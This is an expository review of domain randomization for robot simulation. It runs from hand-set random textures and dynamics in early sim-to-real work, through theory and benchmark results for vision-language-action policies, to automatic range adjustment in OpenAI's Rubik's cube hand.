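# From domain randomization to language-model-directed variation in robot simulation

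## What a robot simulation can vary, and why

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move, and what the robot's cameras and other sensors would record. Engineers use simulators to train the software that controls a robot, and to test that software before it runs on a real robot. In both cases, they vary the simulated world between runs, for example by changing a table's colour, moving a lamp or making a cup more slippery.

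Domain randomization is the random choice of such properties, usually during training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues reported an early success in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained an object detector on crude images with random textures, lights and camera positions, and it worked on real photographs. At first, engineers set the limits of the random draws by hand. Later, algorithms learned to adjust them. Since 2024, language models have made part of the choice. In DrEureka, for example, a language model picks the physical parameters and their ranges. A language model can also propose changes that a person would describe in words, such as adding a second bowl that looks like the first. It is still an open question what choosing changes by their meaning adds to broad random variation, especially when the aim is to find the conditions in which a robot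 fails.

### Simulator, policy, rollout, reward

Time in a simulator advances in short steps. The program keeps a state, which records where every object is and how fast it moves. At each step it receives an action, for instance a command to move the hand two centimetres forward. It computes the next state from equations of motion and contact, and then the image that a camera would take of the result. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a step with two probability distributions. In slightly simplified notation they are

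$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\xi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O_\xi(\cdot \mid s_t),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $o$ the observation, and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) stands for everything the user can set. Masses and friction coefficients enter the first distribution, camera models and lighting the second. Each such quantity is a simulation parameter.

A policy is the learned program that turns observations into actions, and a rollout is one run of it, from the starting position until the task succeeds or time runs out. The user defines a reward, a number for each step that measures how well the task is going. The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later ones counting a little less. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the return, which takes many rollouts. Simulators can supply them. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025)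 reports more than 1.6 million steps per second for an arm opening a drawer, with 16,384 copies of the scene running on eight graphics processors. Imitation learning instead fits the policy to recorded demonstrations.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. These models build on vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Because the instruction is ordinary text, one policy can attempt many tasks.

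Researchers often compare these models on *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated household tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations and an automatic yes-or-no test of success. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open models now succeed in 93 to 98% of episodes in undisturbed scenes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models while disturbing their images, instructions, joint readings, commands or scenes, one disturbance at a time, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%.

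The running example is a LIBERO task in which the arm must pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists the task's instruction, which begins "Pick up the black bowl next to the plate". In this example, five things can vary: the height of the table, the position of a lamp, the angle of the camera, the friction of the bowl, and whether there is a second bowl. LIBERO's own version always includes the second bowl, which is identical to the first except for its position.

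### Why a policy may fail on the real robot

No simulator copies the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference in how well a given policy does in each, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $J$ its expected return.

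*Physical AI* traces the reality gap to four sources, and all of them can affect the bowl task. The simulated bowl may have more friction than the real one, so a grip that held in simulation slips. The simulated camera may lack the glare of a real lamp, so the real hand closes beside the rim. The real table may be lower than any table in training. The success test may be too loose and count a bowl that touches the plate but would slide off. Training can widen the gap, because a policy may earn a high return by exploiting errors in the simulator, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out. For example, a grasp that works only because the simulated fingers sink slightly into the bowl would fail on a real arm.

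Measuring the real robot and correcting the simulator narrows the gap between them, but some difference always remains. Aljalbout and colleagues add that transfer does not require a perfect copy, because a policy that tolerates the differences can still succeed. This is the reason to vary the simulation during training. If the policy can lift bowls across a wide range of friction values, the engineer does not need to know the real bowl's exact friction.

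### Five kinds of variation

**Appearance** covers textures, colours and light. Moving the lamp changes the image and leaves the bowl's weight and position alone.

**Viewpoint**, the position and angle of the camera, matters a great deal to current models. Cui and colleagues changed eleven properties of the robot's setup, one at a time and at five strengths. At the middle strength, moving the camera reduced average success the most, from 93.2% to 44.8%. In the tests of *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), policies misjudged where the target object was when the camera was shifted.

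**Geometry** means the positions and sizes of things, including the height of the table. Cui and colleagues raised or lowered the work surface, along with the objects on it, by 1 to 10 cm. Averaged over all five strengths of this change, π0.5 succeeded in 92.2% of rollouts and X-VLA in only 55.5%, although the two models do almost equally well in undisturbed scenes.

**Dynamics** covers friction, mass and motor strength. These quantities often can't be inferred from a camera image of the motionless scene, and training on varied images helps little. Cui and colleagues compared two models of the same design, one with extra training on varied scenes and images. The extra training raised success under changed camera positions from 59.0 to 78.7%, but it made no difference when motor commands came out too strong or too weak (91.0 against 91.1%).

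**Contents** are the objects present. A user of Isaac Lab can replace a cup with a glass or cutlery, or add objects irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues found that irrelevant extra objects did less harm than any of their other 21 disturbances, with the models keeping on average 78% of their undisturbed success. The choice of object may matter more than the number. *Distracted Robot* (2025) describes one failure in which a robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another in which a robot took a can of a different product instead of the requested soft drink. These examples are not a controlled comparison of similar and dissimilar objects, but they are why the bowl task includes a second bowl rather than, say, a sponge.

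Other papers categorize variation differently. In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) divide domain randomization into visual and dynamics randomization. *LIBERO-Plus* has seven categories, including rewritten instructions and sensor noise, and contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, according to *DIVA* (2026). The kinds of variation also overlap in their effects. For example, lowering a table changes the scene's geometry, but it also changes every camera image.

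### One vector, two objectives

All the settings of a simulation fit into one list of numbers, the parameter vector $\xi$. For the bowl task,

$$\xi = (\text{table height},\ \text{lamp position},\ \text{camera angle},\ \text{bowl friction},\ \text{second bowl}),$$

with the last entry 1 if the second bowl is there and 0 if not. Each value of $\xi$ specifies one simulated world. Vectors in research are longer or more mixed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, vary 25 numbers, among them the coordinates of each object, the pose of the camera, the position of the light and the colour of the table. The eight entries in *ROBOGATE* (2026) include friction from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 0.05 to 2 kg, an obstacle count from 0 to 5, and a choice among four object shapes.

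An engineer randomizes a simulation by choosing a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ and drawing a new $\xi$ for each rollout. In the simplest case, each parameter has a randomization range, set by a lowest and a highest value, and all values in the range are equally likely. Broad randomization means sampling many parameters over wide ranges without regard to how each one affects the task.

Training aims at a policy that does well on average over these draws. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, write the objective as

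$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\, \xi}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t r_t \right] \right].$$

The inner part is the expected return in one fixed world, where $\tau$ is a rollout, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The outer part averages this return over worlds. The training algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J$.

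Testing asks about a policy that no longer changes. The quantity of interest is its failure rate in a given world,

$$f_\pi(\xi) = \Pr(\text{the rollout fails} \mid \pi, \xi),$$

which a tester estimates by running the policy several times at the same $\xi$ and counting. $J$ is a single number for each policy, whereas $f_\pi$ is a whole landscape over possible worlds, and someone searching for failures wants to know where its peaks are.

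A distribution that suits the first purpose can be poor for the second. Suppose that 99 of every 100 tables at which the arm will work are close to the usual height and one is much lower, and that $p$ has the same proportions. Policy A fails in 2% of rollouts at ordinary tables and in 90% at low ones. Policy B fails in 4% at every table. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no discounting, the comparison is:

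| | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Low table in 1% of draws | 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.9% | 4% |
| Low table in 50% of draws | 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 46% | 4% |

Under $p$, the first row, A scores better on the training objective, as it should, because low tables are rare. If a tester then runs A 100 times with tables drawn from the same $p$, the chance that none of them is low is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. On average the test produces two failures at ordinary tables and 0.9 at low ones, so A's one serious weakness hardly stands out. With the distribution in the second row, 50 of the 100 rollouts take place at low tables and about 45 of those fail, which makes the weakness obvious. But training on that distribution would wrongly favour B, which fails more often than A at the tables the robot will actually meet.

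The difference is much larger when failures are rarer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) distinguish failure search, which looks for any condition in which a policy fails, from risk estimation, which measures how often it fails under the usual distribution. They note that the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly in the condition with the highest failure rate, if that condition were known. In tests on five policies that had learned to make a simulated humanoid stand, random sampling from the usual starting positions took a median of about 110,000 rollouts to find one fall, while a search guided by a learned estimate of the failure rate took a median of 33.

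Impossible worlds also do more harm in training than in failure search. Curtis and colleagues warn that too broad a distribution fills training with unsolvable cases and leaves the policy stuck in a poor solution, while too narrow a one leaves it unprepared for reality. In failure search, an impossible world only wastes rollouts, provided the tester recognises it. A 100% failure rate is not enough to identify one, because the policy may be weak under those conditions or the bowl may be out of reach.

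Zhao and colleagues therefore leave out scenes where every rollout fails and look for solvable failure scenes, where the policy sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. This rule discards some real weaknesses. In the underwater tasks of *WasserMan* (2026), the policy failed every time a hatch was moved 4 cm in either direction, but a reference controller still opened it every time. A reference controller can thus show that a scene is solvable even when the policy never succeeds.

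### What makes a variation semantic

A variation is semantic when someone can state it in words and chooses it for its meaning to the task. "Lamp at x = 0.4" gives one coordinate, while "evening light from a window" describes a situation and so sets several parameters together. The light is low and warm, comes from one side, and casts long shadows across the table. Many changes can be described either way, as the bowl task shows.

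| Kind | As numbers | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | table height −8 cm | a low coffee table |
| Appearance | lamp at x = 0.4 m, height 0.3 m, orange | evening light from a window |
| Viewpoint | camera pitch +10° | someone has knocked the camera |
| Dynamics | bowl friction 0.1 | a wet bowl |
| Contents | second bowl = 1, 15 cm from the first | a similar bowl close to the right one |

The simulator receives numbers in either case, so the difference is in how they are chosen. A random sampler can produce evening light by accident, but if the light's height, direction, colour and brightness must each fall in the right fifth of their ranges, and the sampler draws them independently, only about one draw in 625 will work. With a phrase, someone can request evening light directly. A phrase can also keep related properties consistent. *Physical AI* notes that a material's appearance and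 friction are related, so a wet bowl should be both shiny and slippery, but independent draws will often produce a shiny bowl with high friction.

Numbers can distinguish similar scenes more precisely than words can, which matters because a small change can make a policy fail. In one example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), a policy succeeded every time with a cup 20 cm from its original position and never with the cup 24 cm away. The phrase "the cup is farther away" covers both positions. Most points in the parameter space have no short verbal description, and a policy may fail at those too.

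However the scene is changed, the instruction must still make sense. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate. If a random draw puts the bowl at the far end of the table, no bowl fits the description. Zhao and colleagues repair such scenes by moving the objects as little as possible until the description is true again. If a second bowl also stands next to the plate, the instruction fits both, and the policy is not at fault for picking up the "wrong" one.

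## Random textures, lighting, cameras and dynamics within hand-set ranges

Domain randomization predates deep learning. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers added random noise to a robot's simulated sensors and motors in 1995, in what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. Recent methods randomize the simulator's own parameters, such as the position of a lamp or the mass of a leg. Three projects from 2016 and 2017 demonstrated this approach with deep neural networks, in an object detector, a drone and a robot arm.

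### An object detector trained on crude images

Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the coordinates of an object on a table from a single camera image. The network outputs a position rather than an action, so it is not a policy, but a robot can use the position to plan a grasp. The researchers sampled a new scene for every training image.

| Property | Random draw |
|---|---|
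| Textures of objects, table, floor, background and robot | a plain colour, a gradient between two colours, or a checker pattern |
| Extra objects on the table | 0 to 10, with random shapes and positions |
| Camera position | anywhere in a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm |
| Camera direction | up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) away from a fixed point on the table, in each direction |
| Field of view | within 5% of the starting value |
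| Lights | number, position, direction and the highlights they produce |
| Image noise | type and amount |

The box of possible camera positions surrounds a viewpoint that the researchers matched only roughly to the real camera, so they did not need to calibrate the camera. Of the variations in the bowl task, the ranges cover appearance, viewpoint and contents. They leave out table height, which the researchers kept constant, and dynamics, because friction and mass do not affect a still image.

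None of these textures looks like wood or cloth. Tobin and colleagues write that textures and lighting do not have to be physically plausible, and their renderer was not designed for realism. Simple patterns are useful because generating hundreds of thousands of different ones takes almost no computation.

The test consisted of 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric objects, such as a cone and a cube. Each object appeared alone in 20 photographs, among other objects in 20, and partly hidden in 20. The detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average. On simulated images the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the reality gap remained.

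To find out which draws mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the average errors on real photographs, in centimetres:

| Training images | Object alone | Other objects present | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties random | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera always in the same place | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No extra objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

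A detector trained without clutter was nearly as good as the others on an uncluttered table but almost useless on a cluttered one. With 10,000 training images, accuracy also fell sharply when the images shared fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lights.

An error of 1.5 cm is small enough for some grasps. The researchers gave the output of their two most reliable detectors to ordinary motion-planning software, and the robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

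### A drone and a robot arm

A year earlier, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) had trained a complete policy this way in *CAD2RL*. The policy steers a small drone through corridors using one colour camera. It divides each image into a 41 × 41 grid of directions, estimates how safe it would be to fly towards each one, and picks the safest. They trained it in nine simulated hallways with random furniture, lights, wall materials, camera heights and camera angles.

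The drone then flew in two university buildings without having seen a real image. It covered 164 m with 6 collisions in the first building and 55 m with 4 collisions in the second, which had narrower corridors and glossy walls. A simpler controller, which only predicted whether the next metre was free, had 13 and 7 collisions over almost the same distances. Transfer worked, but these flights don't show whether randomization was the reason, because both controllers had learned from randomized images.

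In a separate test to isolate the effect of randomization, Sadeghi and Levine trained four networks to mark free space in an image and compared them on 620 real images from the same two buildings. The network trained on random textures and lights outperformed one trained on the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lights. It also substantially outperformed a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the test buildings. But in one flight, the drone crashed after flying on toward a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it, which was unlike anything in the simulated hallways.

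Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the simulator's physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their simulated arm learned to push an object to a target position while 95 dynamics parameters varied between rollouts. The policy had a memory of the rollout so far. After training only in simulation, it performed about as well on the real arm as on the simulated one.

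### Why random variation can transfer

For images, the explanation starts from a division of the scene into what matters and what does not. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes an image as $o(x, e)$, where $x$ stands for the relevant properties, such as the position of the bowl, and $e$ for the irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the wall. Training minimizes the average error

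$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x, e}\big[\ell(o(x,e),\, y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer is from it. If $y$ does not depend on $e$, and the engineer draws $e$ independently of $x$, the wall's colour carries no information about the bowl's position. A network that relied on it would make larger errors on average, so training pushes the network to ignore it. A real wall is then one more value of $e$.

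This only works if some features appear in every simulated and real image and are enough to predict the answer, which *Domain Randomization for Active Pose Estimation* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2019) states as a working hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible for an object's position, because the object's shape and relative size stay the same when its texture changes. However, these shared features don't guarantee a precise estimate. Ren and colleagues reduced the remaining error from about 2 cm to under 0.5 cm by moving the camera or an object by known amounts, correcting each estimate for the movement, and averaging the results.

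Which properties are relevant also depends on the task. In the bowl task, the instruction specifies a black bowl. If the engineer randomizes that bowl's colour, the policy can no longer use colour to identify it, even though the colour is in the instruction.

Friction and motor strength need a different explanation, because the correct action does depend on them. If a command to move 1 cm moves one arm by 0.8 cm and another by 1.2 cm, no single command is right for both. But a policy that keeps its last command and the resulting hand movement in memory can infer which arm it is controlling and correct the next command. Randomized training rewards this inference because the arm differs in every rollout.

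Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, turn this idea into theorems. They treat the simulator as a set of $M$ possible worlds. Each rollout takes place in one of them, drawn with equal probability, and the policy is not told which. The quantity they bound is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}},$$

the return of the best possible policy for the real world minus the return that the policy $\pi$ gets there. For a rollout of $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the gap can be as large as $H$.

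The central step of the proof starts with a policy that loses at most $C$ points, compared with the best possible policy, in each of the $M$ worlds. Its average loss is then at most $C$. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's average loss is also at most $C$. Its total loss across the $M$ worlds is therefore at most $M \times C$, and because losses cannot be negative, its loss in the real world cannot exceed this total. The remaining step is to find a policy with a small $C$. A policy with memory can achieve this by experimenting until it knows enough about its world, and then acting accordingly.

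If, for every pair of worlds, at least one action has clearly different effects in the two, the gap grows roughly as the cube of the logarithm of $H$. Without that condition, it grows at most as the square root of $H$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A rollout 100 times as long then has a gap about 10 times as large, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Chen, Hu and colleagues also prove that no policy can do better than the square root in the worst case.

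The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The real world must be one of the simulated worlds, and training must find the policy with the highest average return. The robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other within a limited expected time, because otherwise an early mistake can ruin the rest of the rollout. This condition fails when an arm knocks the bowl onto the floor. When parameters are continuous, the random draws must also have some chance of landing close to the real world's values, and small changes near those values must change the return only slightly. Since no simulator contains the real world exactly, the theorems explain how transfer can happen but do not guarantee it for a particular robot.

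### Why wider ranges can hurt

Wider ranges are more likely to include the real world, as Sadeghi and Levine argued, but they also weaken the theoretical bound. For continuous parameters, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If an engineer doubles the width of five independent ranges that already included the real values, that probability falls by a factor of $2^5 = 32$, and the bound becomes at least 32 times weaker. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but it makes sense that wider ranges would increase it, because the policy spends most of its training in worlds unlike the one where it will work.

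Learning also takes longer. Peng, Pinto and colleagues report in *Generalizing from simulation* that randomizing the dynamics made training about three times slower. Learning from images instead of exact positions made it 5 to 10 times slower. As Curtis and colleagues warned, a very wide range can fill training with tasks that no policy could complete.

Randomization can also make a policy too cautious. A robot may walk fast without trouble when its motors respond within 4 milliseconds but fall at the same speed when they take 20. If training includes both delays and the policy cannot tell them apart, the best average return may come from always walking slowly.

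Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, observed this with the Laikago, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. An earlier project had randomized the dynamics but failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues trained their policies with no dynamics randomization, and the real robot trotted and paced (swinging both legs on one side together). It stayed upright with 8 to 10 kg of extra load and with an added delay of 16 milliseconds. The robot's own delay was under 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for its mass was accurate to within about 5%, so the policies could already cope with larger errors than the simulator was likely to contain.

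To explain the earlier failure, the researchers brought back two design choices from that work. They either removed the body's velocity from the policy's inputs or made the motors hold their target angles more stiffly. Policies with either change failed on the real robot, even when trained with randomization. The randomization ranges were 0.8 to 1.2 times the normal mass, 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal inertia, 0 to 20 milliseconds of delay, and 20 units either way for motor stiffness. For the pacing gait, each row below gives the average limits of three policies in simulation and whether the gait worked on the real robot.

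| Design | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity input, no randomization | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | success |
| No velocity input, no randomization | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failure |
| No velocity input, randomization | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failure |

Randomization more than tripled the delay that the policies without velocity input could tolerate, but the real robot did not need this extra tolerance. Randomization also halved the extra mass they could carry, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. With the original design, randomization reduced the robot's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

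Xie and colleagues found that randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, raised the delay a policy could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on the real robot. They advise first testing which errors make a policy fail, then randomizing only the corresponding parameters.

The study covers one robot and fairly gentle gaits. Its policies also had no memory and received only the robot's current state, so they could not identify the delay or the mass from past movements. In the theory of Chen, Hu and colleagues, randomization helps through this kind of identification. Part of the excessive caution may therefore come from the lack of memory rather than the ranges. Xie and colleagues themselves mention walking policies with memory for which randomization was necessary, though it varied the terrain and not the robot's body.

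### Early comparisons of visual factors

By 2020 many projects randomized textures, lights and objects together, which made it hard to tell what each contributed. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) measured some of these contributions separately. They used networks to estimate the position and orientation of four simple objects from a colour image. They varied the camera's position within a 70 × 40 × 50 cm box around the object, a far wider range than Tobin and colleagues had used, but kept the object's colour within 10% of the real one.

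The first experiment varied image quality. Alghonaim and Johns rendered 30,000 randomized images of each object at each of eight quality levels, then tested the networks on 100 real photographs per object. With the crudest images, the average position error across the image was 4.4 cm. Adding directional lights reduced it to 1.4 cm, and better shadows and smoother edges eventually brought it to 0.5 cm. The best images took about three times as long to render (27 milliseconds instead of 8), but replacing a quarter of the crude images with good ones reduced the error considerably for the same total rendering time.

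This result can be reconciled with earlier work if variety and accurate light both help, and a realistic image of a single place cannot replace variety. Tobin and colleagues succeeded with a crude renderer, but they did not compare renderers. Sadeghi and Levine's random hallways beat a realistic scan, but the scan showed one building without random textures. Alghonaim and Johns randomized the scene at every quality level.

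In their second experiment, the real photographs had unfamiliar backgrounds and contained objects such as cups, books and candles. The researchers compared training sets with plain backgrounds, ordinary photographs as backgrounds, random textures, extra objects, or both textures and extra objects. Combining textures and extra objects worked best. Extra objects alone helped more than textures alone for estimating position, and photographic backgrounds were among the worst. Even the best networks could miss the target when another object of the same colour stood nearby, and a second black bowl would pose the same difficulty.

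Both experiments measured how well a network locates an object, which is only part of what a policy has to do. In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) tested whether such measurements predict how well policies perform. They trained networks with different randomization settings and chose the settings that best helped a network locate three coloured cubes in 250 recorded real scenes. They then used those settings to train policies for seven tasks, including stacking cubes, sweeping up small pieces of foam and straightening a rope. Policies trained without adaptation for the real world had failed completely on the real robot. Those trained with the chosen settings succeeded in 93% of attempts on average, and settings that improved cube localization also improved the policies. An engineer can therefore compare many ranges on stored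 photographs instead of running the robot for each one.

In one comparison, Garcia and colleagues tested procedural textures against a library of 1,203 realistic, high-quality materials. The procedural textures were checkers, gradients, noise and plain colours, much like those of Tobin and colleagues. Although implausible patterns can work, Garcia and colleagues used the high-quality textures in their final method. They kept other ranges plausible as well. They never placed a lamp under the table, and because some tasks depended on colour, they left the objects' textures alone and shifted their colours only slightly.

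### Appearance against spatial variation in vision-language-action models

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a vision-language-action model, using more than 10,000 rollouts on a real robot. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 100 simulated demonstrations for each task and training condition and no real ones.

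The researchers varied five factors. Background textures, lighting and irrelevant objects on the table changed the scene's appearance. The two spatial factors were table height, which varied by up to 3 cm either way, and camera position, which varied by up to 1 cm. On the real robot, they tested each policy in a plain scene and then with other backgrounds, lights, irrelevant objects or versions of the target object. Each single-task percentage below comes from 260 real rollouts, and the average covers all five tasks.

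| Varied in training | Ring a bell | Stack two bowls | Hit a block with a hammer | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 3.1% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 31.5% | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 40.4% | 2.7% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 23.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 36.9% | 49.6% | 6.5% | 26.6% |
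| Table height, camera and background | 47.7% | 60.0% | 8.5% | 34.2% |
| All five | 49.7% | 63.1% | 11.5% | 37.8% |

Randomizing table height and camera position helped most, even though the ranges were only a few centimetres. Randomizing appearance as well improved results further, and varying all five factors together gave the best result on every task. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation teaches the model to connect camera images with the movements required. A simpler reason may also be that a real camera and table are never exactly where the simulator puts them, so this mismatch affects every real rollout, whereas an unusual tablecloth affects only some.

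Table height's place in the ranking is clearer than the camera's. In the bowl-stacking task, policies trained with a varied camera succeeded 110 times in 260 rollouts, against 105 for those trained with varied backgrounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the ranges, so a study that moved the table by 3 mm, or used 10 background textures instead of a library of 11,000, might have found a different order.

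Irrelevant objects were essential in the earlier studies, so their weak effect here is surprising. The effect was weak even in the real rollouts with irrelevant objects on the table, where policies trained with such objects succeeded in 32 of 360 cases, compared with 55 for policies trained with varied table heights and 14 for policies trained without variation. Perhaps these models fail so often at the movement itself that learning to ignore clutter gains them little, whereas a detector like Tobin and colleagues' does not control movement.

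Jin and colleagues also varied how often the simulator makes a new draw. In the experiments above, it drew new values once per demonstration. In the alternative, it drew a new background, light or camera position at every step, so that the scene flickered while the arm moved. Table height and irrelevant objects still changed only between demonstrations, because a table that jumps during a grasp would spoil the task. Success on the real robot, averaged over the five tasks, was:

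| Varied in training | New draw per demonstration | New draw per step |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

The researchers argue that a policy cannot get used to a background that keeps changing, so it attends to the objects that matter. The number of draws may also matter. One hundred demonstrations with one draw each contain at most 100 backgrounds, well below the 1,000 or so sets of textures that Tobin and colleagues' detector needed. A new draw at every step yields thousands of backgrounds, because the demonstrations last between 85 and 313 steps on average, depending on the task.

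Besides randomization, more realistic images also raised success on the real robot, although the gain was small beyond a medium level of quality. Realistic physics helped less than realistic images, even when the comparison was a simulator with almost no friction or gravity. In a version of the model adapted for reinforcement learning, average success rose from 5.6% to 33.4% after reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulation, and to 42.8% when the simulation varied during training.

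A factor that helps little in training can still cause many failures in a test. The policies trained on all five factors succeeded in 51% of real rollouts in the plain scene, 45% under changed lighting, and 25% with irrelevant objects on the table. Irrelevant objects caused the most failures, although adding them to training had helped least. In the simulated LIBERO tests of Chen, Li and colleagues, however, such objects were the least harmful of 22 disturbances, so a tester cannot assume that different policies have the same weakness.

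## Algorithms that adjust the ranges

Engineers who set ranges by hand usually find them by trial and error. They train a policy in the randomized simulator, try it on the real robot, and if it fails, change the ranges and train again (Ramos, Possas and Fox, *BayesSim*, 2019). From 2018 on, researchers automated this loop with algorithms that adjust the ranges based on how often the policy succeeds in simulation, how much its behaviour changes when a parameter changes, or data from the real robot.

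### Widening a range after success

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy moved the fingers. The ranges came from an algorithm called automatic domain randomization. It begins with no variation at all, because the lower and upper boundaries of each parameter start at the same value. It then repeats four steps:

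1. Pick one parameter at random, and one of its two boundaries.
2. Run the policy with that parameter exactly at the boundary, drawing all the others from their current ranges.
3. Count the successes in the rollout. A success is one completed face turn or one flip of the whole cube, and a rollout ends after 50 successes, a drop or a time-out.
4. After 240 such rollouts, average the counts. If the average is 20 or more, move the boundary outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone. Then discard the 240 counts and start collecting again.

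Half of all rollouts test a boundary in this way, and the other half draw every parameter from its current range. The policy learns from both.

For example, the simulator sets the size of the cube to $5.7\,\text{cm} \times e^{0.15\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the number that the algorithm adjusts. The averages in this example are invented, but the thresholds and step size are real.

| Update | Upper boundary of λ | Largest cube | Average successes | Result |
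|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 5.700 cm | 31 | widen to 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 5.717 cm | 24 | widen to 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 5.734 cm | 14 | no change |
| 4 | 0.04 | 5.734 cm | 9 | narrow to 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 5.717 cm | 22 | widen to 0.04 |

The average can fall between updates 3 and 4 even though the cube is no larger, because the ranges of other parameters may have widened. By the end of training, cube sizes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. With these settings, the upper boundary must move outward about 49 more times than inward to reach 6.6 cm, which takes more than 11,000 rollouts for one boundary of one parameter.

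The researchers tested the policies on the real hand with a fixed sequence of 43 successes, which is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. Each policy had ten attempts.

| Ranges | Training | Average successes | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic | two weeks, same computing power | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic | months, more computing power | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
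| Automatic | months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

Only the first two rows can be compared fairly, because the policies in the last two also had far more training, and the team changed the network and the simulator along the way. In the first two rows, the automatic ranges helped a little, but the hand still came nowhere near solving the cube. All four policies used sensors inside the cube to read the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the best policy averaged 12.8 successes and never finished the sequence.

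The result was clearer on an easier task, turning a plain block to a requested orientation. After two weeks of training with equal computing power, the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real robot hand, compared with 2.7 for the policy trained with manually set ranges. In simulation, with parameters drawn from the manually set ranges, the two policies performed about equally well (40.5 and 42.5).

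The manually set ranges were out of date, however. The team had tuned them over several months for an earlier version of the robot hand, on which a policy averaged 18.8 successes. The same policy averaged only 4.0 on the rebuilt hand. The two-week comparison therefore shows that automatic ranges can save an engineer from retuning after a hardware change. It doesn't show that they beat ranges tuned for the current robot, although the best policy trained with automatic ranges reached 32.0 after much longer training.

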